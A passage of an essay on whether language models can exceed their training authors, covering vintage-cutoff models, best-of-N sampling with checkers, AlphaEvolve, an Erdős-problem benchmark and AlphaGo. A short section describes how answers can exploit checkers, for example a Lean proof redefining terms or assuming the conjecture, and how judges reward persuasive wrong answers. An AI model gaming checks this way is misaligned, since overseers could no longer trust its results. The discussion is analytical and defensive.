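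The plateau makes sense because once a model has no useful information about a decade, the next decade can't be much more surprising. Leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s may also have delayed the rise. TypewriterLM and similar models show the same pattern, but for some, surprise starts to rise shortly before the cutoff, probably because people keep writing about an event for decades, so the training data contains less about the most recent events.

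The measure combines several things. A description that mentions astronauts or software is surprising for its vocabulary alone. Many events were also unpredictable, so even an ideal forecaster in 1930 would have found them surprising. Suppose that this forecaster, having read everything talkie read, would have given an event probability p, and talkie gave it probability q. Talkie's surprise is then

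$$-\log_2 q = -\log_2 p + \log_2\frac{p}{q}$$

The first term on the right is the surprise that nobody could have avoided, and the second is the extra surprise due to talkie's weakness as a forecaster. If p is 1/4 and q is 1/32, the total is 5 bits, of which the first term accounts for 2 and the second for 3.

Nobody knows p, so a single model's surprise can't be divided up in this way. But p is the same for every model trained on the same texts, so it cancels out when we compare two such models. If a larger model's surprise at the same event is 4 bits, the smaller model could have avoided at least 1 of its 5 bits. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasts improve with model size and get worse further into the future. They would still have to check that a larger model is better at predicting the events themselves and not just the newspaper's style.

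### Python for a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could write programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. The prompt contained a few working Python functions as examples, followed by a problem from HumanEval, a standard programming test. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the researchers counted the problems it solved at least once.

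The vintage models did far worse than models with the same architecture trained on modern data, which includes code. Their scores rose slowly but steadily as the researchers used more computation for training. All of their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

The best of these solutions decodes a simple cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that makes the right one-character change only once in a hundred attempts would still pass this test more than half the time.

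In most of the earlier experiments, the prompt pointed to a kind of author that the model had read. Here the prompt demonstrated a skill that no author in the data had, and the model learned a little of it from the examples alone, so it generalized very slightly beyond the data. Leakage is an unlikely explanation, because a preface from 1960 that slipped into the data might mention the United Nations but could not contain Python.

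However, the result doesn't show that a model can exceed the ability of the authors it was trained on, because a good mathematician from 1930 could probably have learned to write much longer programs from the same examples.

### Showing a Victorian model the evidence

In a project called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried to get a model to make a discovery in physics. He spent about a month training a small model, GPT-1900, on text from before 1900, then gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity.

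*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, sets out the stages of training:

1. Train the model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900.
2. Continue training on physics texts.
3. Train it on chosen examples of physics questions and answers.
4. Reward it for working out why 19th-century physics can't explain certain evidence, such as radioactive decay or the way light knocks electrons out of metal.

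This version scored 0.58 on Hla's own physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher. The model concluded from experiments on light that light "must be composed of disconnected parts", which is close to the idea behind quantum theory. But it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

The remark about light may not have been new to the model. Isaac Newton suggested in 1704 that light consists of small bodies, and many books from before 1900 discuss his view. Einstein's 1905 proposal was more specific, because it tied the energy of each packet of light to its frequency. This implies that brighter light of the same colour should knock out more electrons but not faster ones. If the model had stated that relation, or predicted the result before seeing it, its answer would have been much harder to explain as a memory of Newton.

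The last stage of training also helped the model, because rewarding it for explaining why the old physics fails revealed that the old physics fails. Physicists in 1900 had no such help and had to decide for themselves whether an odd result called for a new theory or a better experiment.

Hla has also trained a companion model, *GPT-1905*, with 3.29 billion parameters, on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its training data covers Max Planck's early work on quanta but not special relativity. Giving both models the same questions could help show how much Planck's work contributes, though GPT-1905 was also trained on almost twice as much text.

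### A test with a cutoff of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He has said that current systems clearly can't.

A proposal called the Einstein Test turns this kind of question into a procedure:

1. The developers submit the design of their system and the way they train it.
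2. A committee chooses a scientific breakthrough without telling them in advance, and collects what people knew before it. The developers may train the system on this material.
3. The testers describe the problem that scientists faced at the time. They have to avoid emphasizing facts whose importance became clear only later.
4. The system may ask for experimental results. The testers provide any that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If an experiment was impossible at the time, the system may propose another way to get at the question.
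5. The run ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

The fourth step makes the test quite different from prompting a model for a paper by a great physicist, because a system that can request experiments gains information that is in neither its training data nor its prompt. The test also leaves open how much time and computing power a system may use, and how many breakthroughs it has to reproduce.

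The cutoff date matters a great deal. Einstein published the central idea of general relativity, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in a review he wrote in 1907. A complete library from 1911 would contain that idea, so Hassabis's test mostly measures whether a model can finish a theory that Einstein had already begun. A cutoff in early 1907 would make the test much harder. Language matters too, because Einstein wrote in German and talkie's training text is mostly English.

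### Zahavy's missing jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could do only part of this work. He also works at Google DeepMind, and he divides reasoning into three kinds:

- **Deduction** works out what follows from given premises, as in a proof.
- **Induction** finds a general rule in many observations.
- **Abduction** invents an explanation for something surprising.

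He grants that language models are good at induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but argues that neither could have produced general relativity.

Induction requires a pattern in the data that current theory gets wrong, and in 1907 there was almost none. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and experiments had confirmed one of its assumptions, that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had very little error to reduce, and adding a planet would have been the easiest way to remove it.

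Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly have derived general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. It might even have saved him time by checking assumptions systematically. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations conflicted with Newton's law in weak fields. Einstein took two more years to find the mistake. However, a model could not have deduced Einstein's new assumptions from the old ones.

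Einstein found his central premise by imagining an experience. A person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and a physicist in an accelerating lift in space would see objects drop as they do on Earth. Zahavy calls this kind of thought experiment manipulative abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* contrasts it with ordinary abduction, such as a doctor picking the most likely disease from a known list. Zahavy argues that language models can do ordinary abduction but not the manipulative kind, because they know about falling only from text. He proposes connecting AI systems to simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

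### Replies to Zahavy

Zahavy reports no experiment, and general relativity is an extreme case. He acknowledges that Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, had direct experimental support, because physicists had looked for changes in the speed of light due to the Earth's motion and found none. Quantum theory also began with measurements that contradicted the old physics. Even if Zahavy is right about general relativity, a model might still make discoveries like these, where the data shows a clear error in the existing theory. Hla's experiment involves this easier kind of discovery.

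A language model's training errors come from predicting text, including arguments between physicists, rather than from predicting the motion of planets. Ernst Mach's criticism of Newton's idea of absolute space, which influenced Einstein, was in print well before 1900. Learning what bothered physicists would help a model predict their papers, even where the measurements and the theory agree. Zahavy accepts part of this, since he thinks an AI could notice that the theory of electromagnetism contradicts Newton's idea of absolute time. But he thinks finding the contradiction falls far short of finding the premise that removes it.

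Intuition about the world may also come from sources other than a body. Zahavy mentions the astronomer Johannes Kepler, whose belief that the sun must be central came from philosophy. The writer Ian Leslie writes in a newsletter that Michael Faraday expected the forces of nature to be connected partly because he believed that one God had made them. A model can learn such convictions from old books, but those books contain many others, most of which led to no discoveries in physics, and a model that predicts the books' authors has no obvious reason to pursue the right one.

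Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, and says that mathematics and computer science would need a different kind of imagined experience. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which Levine and colleagues name as a possible target for vintage models, is therefore a useful second test. If a model trained on text up to 1930 failed both tests, its lack of physical experience would be a less convincing explanation.

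Researchers can also test large modern models by disguising old discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark results as puzzles without the technical terms of their field and ask models to reconstruct the solution. This avoids the weakness of small vintage models, but a modern model may still recognize the discovery. The model also doesn't have to choose which question to ask, which may be the hardest part of making the discovery.

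### Three reasons for failing

When a vintage model fails to predict a later author, it may lack information that nobody had at the time. It may also reason too poorly to use the information it has. Or it may be able to do the task, but the prompt doesn't elicit that ability.

Only the first of these is specific to the future. No reader of 1930 newspapers could have worked out the exact date of a later assassination, so a model's failure to predict it is not evidence about the model's ability. General relativity is different because Einstein did work it out.

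Current vintage models often fail for the second reason, since they do poorly on material from their own time. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past. The table shows some of its scores on tasks where models had to write their answers, including filling in passages missing from old texts.

| Model | Missing passages | Knowledge of the period | Fit with the right date |
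|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 1.5 | 20.3 | 54.4 |
| Talkie, post-trained | 6.3 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.1 | 50.2 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 94.4 | 94.8 |

Talkie sounds right for its date but can answer far fewer questions about the period than the large modern models can. Those models were probably trained on many of the same old books, along with a century of later writing about them. If a model can't answer ordinary questions about the science of 1911, its failure to discover general relativity is no evidence for Zahavy's argument. A fair test would first check whether the model can derive results already in its training text, such as the equations of special relativity.

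Results also depend on the prompt. When *Chronologic* compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, instead of asking them to write one, the talkie base model came first in every category. This is partly because modern models can give a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to a genuine one in old prose. Choosing an answer is also easier than writing one. Still, the base model's probabilities contain information that its written answers don't show. Post-training improved the style of talkie's answers far more than their accuracy.

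Talkie's forecasts show how hard it can be to tell these failures apart. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, asked about 2026, described steamships taking ten days from London to New York. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. Talkie may have reasoned badly, or it may have predicted an author from well before 1930, since the question gave no date for the author. According to David Duvenaud, in a post quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey*, talkie has no standing instructions that give the date and isn't capable enough to work out its own cutoff.

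When talkie was asked whether a second world war was coming, its answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer included a warning that old hostilities in Europe could still start a conflict. This was quite a good prediction of what someone in the 1920s would have written. The forecast itself was wrong, even though talkie had learned some details of the Second World War from leaked text.

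The same would apply to a much stronger model trained on text up to 1911. If asked for a new paper on gravity, it should predict one by an ordinary physicist of the time, and almost no physicist then was about to discover general relativity. Dating the prompt 1915 would cause the same problems that future dates cause for modern models.

Because the later text exists, an experimenter can give a vintage model trained on text up to 1930 the first page of Turing's paper, then the first two, and so on. If the model's loss on Turing's next argument fell much faster than it does for an ordinary paper of the same difficulty, that would suggest the model can follow a better author once it has seen enough of his work. The experimenter could also compare the probability the model gives to Turing's next step with the probability it gives to a plausible but wrong one. If the model gave the right step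 a higher probability but never wrote it when asked for a new paper, it would have some of the ability, and the problem would be the prompt. If it still gave the wrong step a higher probability when given most of the paper, better prompting would probably not help.

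## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

Suppose a model writes a correct new proof once in a million attempts. In a million attempts, it has about a 63% chance of writing the proof at least once, and if it does, a proof-checking program can pick it out. Together, the model and the checker would then have produced a proof that no author in the training data wrote.

### How much N samples buy

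If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N samples succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each sample has a probability p = 1% of success, 100 samples contain at least one success 63% of the time, and 300 samples do 95% of the time. Finding the first success takes 1/p samples on average, so an answer that is half as likely takes twice as many samples to find.

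The proof that a network sampled at temperature 1 can't beat its best source still holds, because it is about the average reward of the samples, which stays at 1% here. A low-temperature vote would discard an answer this rare, but a checker keeps it.

We can also measure how far selection moves the model's outputs away from its usual ones. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Its unit is the nat if we use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the best of N samples, the calculation goes as follows:

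1. Give every answer a rank v, the share of the model's answers that it beats. If no two answers tie, the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1.
2. The best of N samples ranks below v only if all N do, which has probability vᴺ. The density of its rank is therefore N vᴺ⁻¹.
3. The divergence of this density from the even spread is

$$\int_0^1 N v^{N-1}\ln\left(N v^{N-1}\right)dv=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

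*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same integral in a proof, as an upper bound on the divergence. The true divergence is smaller when the model often repeats answers. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, the divergence can't exceed one bit, however many samples we take.

| Samples | Most that the distribution can move | Average position of the best answer |
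|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 bits | Top 33% |
| 32 | 3.6 bits | Top 3% |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | Top 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 9.5 bits | Top 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 bits | Top 0.0001% |

Once N is large, each doubling of N adds about one bit. The figure for 32 samples is less than the 5 bits for a one-in-32 outcome because the best of 32 samples is in the top 1/32 only 64% of the time.

### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

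In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now obsolete. They measured what they call coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Their tests included competition mathematics (MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite).

| Model and test | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples | Samples |
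|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |

On SWE-bench Lite, the best system of the time solved 43% of the bug reports with one attempt. Repeated sampling could be cheaper than a stronger model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

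Coverage grows much more slowly than the formula with a single p predicts. If Pythia had a 0.27% chance on every problem, 10,000 samples would solve practically all of them. It solved 57%, so its successes must be concentrated on some problems, and its chance on many others is probably below one in 10,000. Brown and colleagues found that a curve of the form c ≈ exp(akᵇ) often fits the results, where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are fitted constants. On CodeContests, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code.

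The 57% should also be discounted somewhat, because an answer on MATH counted as correct if its final result matched the answer key, whatever the reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 99, random guessing would almost certainly find it within 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems by a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. But a 160-million-parameter model on competition problems may well have been guessing. Bug fixes are better evidence, because the program has to pass tests and a patch is harder to guess than a number.

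Checking samples against an answer key also requires having the answer in advance. This can measure what a model is able to produce, but unsolved problems have no answer key.

### Checking each step

Selecting whole answers becomes hopeless when an answer needs many steps to go right. If a model gets each step of a 100-step argument right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tries per second, the average wait would be about 40 trillion years.

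If a program can check each step before the model goes on, each step takes two tries on average and the whole argument takes about 200. The table shows the cases in between, in which the program checks a block of steps at a time and the model rewrites the block if any step is wrong.

| Steps between checks | Average attempts | Average steps written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 640 | 3,200 |
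| 10 | 10,240 | 102,400 |
| 50 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³² |

If an argument has L steps and each is sampled correctly with probability p, getting a correct argument takes about p⁻ᴸ attempts when only whole arguments are checked, but about L/p step attempts when each step is checked. The final argument is equally improbable in both cases, at 100 bits, but stepwise checking keeps each correct step and resamples only the ones that fail.

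Stepwise checking may also make the model more likely to get each step right as the argument goes on. If the program deletes each wrong line before the model continues, the prompt contains only correct work, which suggests that a skilled author wrote it.

The check has to detect progress, which is difficult. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from the lines before it, but a valid line may not bring the proof any closer to completion. Few research problems come with a test that can show, after step 37, whether the argument is making progress. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve avoid this difficulty by working on problems where every intermediate result has a score.

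### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator. One problem they applied it to is how large a cap set can be. A cap set is a collection of points, chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three in a line.

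In FunSearch, the model writes a short program that builds a cap set, rather than writing the set itself. According to *Materials science in the era of large language models*, small validation programs check whether the set is valid and measure its size. The model then receives some of the best programs and combines aspects of them into new ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that the method surpassed the best-known results on important problems.

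Its successor is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as a loop:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any new version.
2. The system draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash or the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, proposes changes to one of the programs.
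4. The system runs the changed program and scores it. It can run easy tests first, to drop bad programs cheaply.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. A method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known method for 13 other matrix sizes. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known construction on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

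The program behind the new matrix methods needed 15 successive changes. If each had a 1% chance of being proposed (an invented figure), the model would write all 15 at once in one of every 10³⁰ attempts. A loop that scored each attempt and kept the improvements would need about 1,500. Real changes depend on each other, and some help only in combination, but this is how a loop can reach a program that its model would almost never write in one attempt.

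An experiment by Novikov and colleagues supports this account. They ran a version that gave the model the same starting program every time, so it could not build on its earlier successes. With the same amount of computation, this version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem, so the gains came from reusing results as well as from taking many samples.

FunSearch used millions of samples and AlphaEvolve used thousands, which is about a thousand times fewer, or roughly 10 bits. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls this remarkable and wants an explanation. AlphaEvolve's models are much stronger and its prompts contain more information, which should raise the chance that a proposal helps. It also uses more computation per sample, since testing one program can take around 100 compute-hours. The two systems worked on partly different problems, so the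 comparison is rough.

Davis is less impressed by the records themselves. The 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so it could need up to 144 real multiplications. The upper bound for the sphere problem is 868, so the true answer could be much higher than 593. He also points out that the team listed only the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, and didn't report how much human time or how many runs each result took.

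The missing human time matters because people do some of the selecting. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer it to valid solutions. Whoever wrote the scoring function therefore deserves part of the credit for a record.

The loop also works with models other than Google's. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that gets strong results with models anyone can download. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

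### Unsolved problems on a fixed budget

Records such as AlphaEvolve's show how many problems a system solved, but often not how many it failed or the cost. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to measure all three in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Paul Erdős was a 20th-century mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, each interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

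A model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a separate program checks the result. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. During an attempt, the model can write and run code, search an offline library of mathematics papers and check partial results in Lean, so one attempt is much more than one sample and may include a great deal of stepwise selection.

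Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, and Bloom tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and others worked on the same problems. Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks the benchmark and lists every solution, whoever found it.

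| What the count includes | Solved, out of 68 | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's benchmark run | 2 | $300 per conjecture, about $20,000 in all |
| All of Epoch AI's attempts with Astra | 5 | Over $220,000 in all |
| Solutions by anyone, up to 29 October 2026 | 17 | No common budget |

Only the first row allows a fair comparison between models. The last row includes many solutions from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October. It shows that a quarter of the problems had been solved within about two months, but not how many attempts that took or how much they cost.

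The repeated attempts also give a rough idea of p. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. For these five, another attempt is often worth the money. But Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at 56 of the others, and all failed. If Astra had a 5% chance each time, it would fail 172 times in a row only about once in 7,000 cases. With a 1% chance, it would do so 18% of the time. The attempts had different budgets, so this is approximate, but it suggests that a few more tries at the same price would rarely solve the remaining problems.

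The budget was slightly off because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the tests began, and the testing software used an older model's prices instead. Astra's failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405. But Astra had planned its work around the wrong figure, and might have done better or worse with the right one.

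That third solution disproved a conjecture from 1931. Erdős had asked how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. The first n powers of two have this property, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős thought that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that, for any fraction you choose, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

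The system solved these problems when no author in its training data had, but it is harder to say whether that makes it more capable than all of them. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas in a new way, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from an old one. One of Astra's first two solutions uses an elementary argument. A method that checks a million combinations of known techniques can find a proof that people missed, even if they knew every technique in it.

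### When the checker makes mistakes

Lean practically never accepts a wrong proof. Most checkers do accept some wrong answers, and then extra samples stop helping. If a checker passes every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, the chance that a passed answer is right is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

N doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more samples doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be right. It only makes it more likely that some answer passes. The table uses a checker that passes 5% of wrong answers.

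| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that a passed answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Repeated sampling is most useful when p is small, and that is exactly when an imperfect checker is least reliable.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this in practice. They had models write short programs, kept those that passed the ordinary tests of the HumanEval benchmark, and ran them through a much larger set of hidden tests. One program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Several models were so unreliable that no number of samples would have let them match a single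 answer from GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also worked out when to stop sampling. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, a program that passes is worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. This is because easy tasks are usually solved within a few tries, so a task still unsolved after five is probably a hard one, where false successes are more common.

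Errors in stepwise checking build up in a similar way. Suppose the checker lets through 1% of wrong steps in the 100-step argument. About 1% of accepted steps are then wrong, and all 100 are right only 37% of the time. A reliable test of the finished argument would fix this, since the model could start again after each failure and would need fewer than three runs on average.

A checker that rejects some correct answers does less harm than one that accepts wrong ones, because it only wastes samples. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, some solutions known to be correct failed the tests.

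### Selecting what looks good

Without tests or a proof checker, people often use a second model to judge the answers. The judge's score depends partly on quality and partly on other features the judge rewards. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong but so persuasive that the judge scores it above every right answer. The best of 10 samples will be such an answer about 1% of the time, the best of 1,000 about 63% of the time, and the best of 10,000 almost always. Past a certain point, taking more samples produces worse answers with higher scores. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Leo Gao and others in which optimizing for a model's scores could lower true quality.

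Real judges can also miss rare right answers. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried to find those answers with majority votes and a model trained to score solutions, but the success rate of the best method only rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

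A strict checker also needs protection from the answers it checks. A Lean submission could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, or add the conjecture as an assumption. The benchmark's proof checker rejects both, and it runs outside the model's workspace so that the model can't alter it. The more answers a system tries, the more likely it is to find any loophole that exists, even if nothing in the system is trying to cheat.

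### Fields without a cheap test

Many fields have no automatic checker like Lean. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need manual experiments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point about OpenAI's mathematical results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. You can't check whether you are right in cancer research, military strategy or most real decisions the way you can in mathematics.

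The price of each test limits how much selection people can afford. At one cent per test, a million tests cost $10,000 and provide up to 18.5 bits of selection. If each test is a clinical study that costs $1 million, 1,000 tests cost $1 billion and provide up to 8.5 bits.

Even in mathematics, a test can take a lot of work to set up. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom add that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, and their benchmark supplies the questions. Nobody has a program that can tell a real solution to AI alignment from a merely convincing one, so sampling a million versions of the imagined alignment paper and keeping the best would mostly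 select for being convincing.

### Where the optimizer is

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) divides AlphaEvolve into a generator, which is the language model, and an evaluator, which the user usually supplies. The search happens in the loop that connects them. The language model doesn't have to search for good answers or represent the goal internally, as long as it gives good answers some probability.

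The chance of finding the right answer by sampling depends on how much probability the model gives it. A program that typed 100 characters at random from a set of 30 would produce a particular answer about once in 2⁴⁹¹ attempts. If a language model writes it once in a million attempts, or about 2²⁰, then learning from human text has supplied 471 of the 491 bits needed to find it, and the checker supplies the last 20. A search on top of a good predictor can therefore succeed where blind search would never finish, but it fails when the predictor gives the right answer too little probability, as Pythia did in the programming contests.

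The number of samples is a poor measure of a search's strength. The best of 200 whole answers is at most about 6 bits away from the model's usual output, but 200 checked steps were enough for the 100-bit argument. Limiting such a system requires looking at what it reuses as well as how much it samples.

AlphaEvolve also contains a second search. For many of the mathematical problems, the programs it evolves are themselves search programs, each given a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. An impressive result can therefore come from running a search program on an ordinary computer, with the model only suggesting the edits that produced that program.

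The loop also makes modest use of author conditioning. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt shows one program with an accuracy of 0.796 and another with 0.862, and includes a request for an improvement. This resembles asking a game network for a score above any it has seen, but the request goes only slightly past the current record. The evaluator rejects attempts that fall short, and each success becomes an example in a later prompt, so the model never has to jump straight to a score far outside its experience.

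Only some of these systems used a pure predictor. Pythia was trained only to predict, and Novikov and colleagues describe FunSearch's models as trained solely on code. These two are the best evidence that selection can get new or rare results out of prediction alone. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-6 Astra are assistants that their developers also trained by reward. Reward training makes successful answers more probable before anyone starts sampling, so it may have done some of the search already. Astra's proofs therefore show what a reward-trained model can do with tools, a checker and $300, but not how often a model trained only to predict mathematicians would have found them.

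## Assistants trained by reward after imitation

GPT-6 Astra's proofs suggest that today's strongest systems have passed any limit set by human authors. But OpenAI trained Astra by reward as well as by prediction, and it is unclear whether reward training gives a model new ability or mostly brings out ability it gained from prediction.

DeepMind built one Go program that began by imitating human players and another that was trained without any human games.

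### AlphaGo

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe how they built AlphaGo:

1. Train a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move that a strong human player made.
2. Copy this network and have the copy play against earlier versions of itself. Raise the probability of its moves when it wins and lower it when it loses.
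3. Train another network to estimate who will win, using 30 million positions from games the copy played against itself.
4. During a real game, search ahead. The imitation network suggests which moves to explore, and the network from step 3 and fast simulated games judge where they lead.

The imitation network predicted 57.0% of the human moves in positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network. The copy beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program with an amateur rank of 2 dan that simulated 100,000 games before each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

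With search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

The improvement came from the search and from rewarding a copy of the imitation network for winning, whether or not a person would have made the same moves. No one asked the imitation network to play like a better player at any stage.

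The reward-trained copy was the stronger player, but the search worked better with the imitation network. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one. Researchers later found a similar loss of variety in language models.

### How AlphaGo Zero turned search into skill

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, did away with the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and repeated a cycle:

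1. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search explores 1,600 continuations, guided by those estimates. It then gives each move a new probability, based on how often it explored that move.
3. The program draws a move from the new probabilities and plays on until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's probabilities and the winner.

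Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move captures a large group of stones and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 75%. In a similar position later, the network will favour the move before any search begins, so the search can use more of its simulations to explore what happens afterwards.

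If π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's, the part of the training loss that concerns moves is

$$-\sum_{\text{moves}} \pi \log p$$

AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict moves using the same cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models. The player it predicts is itself with time to search, which is usually much stronger than the network alone. As the network improves, that player improves too, whereas the authors in a fixed collection of human text do not.

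The ratings below come from a tournament between the different versions. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

| Program | What it learned from | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | Its own searched games | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Human games, then games against itself | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Human games, then games against itself | Yes | 3,739 |
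| AlphaGo Master | Human data and AlphaGo Zero's method | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Its own searched games | Yes | 5,185 |

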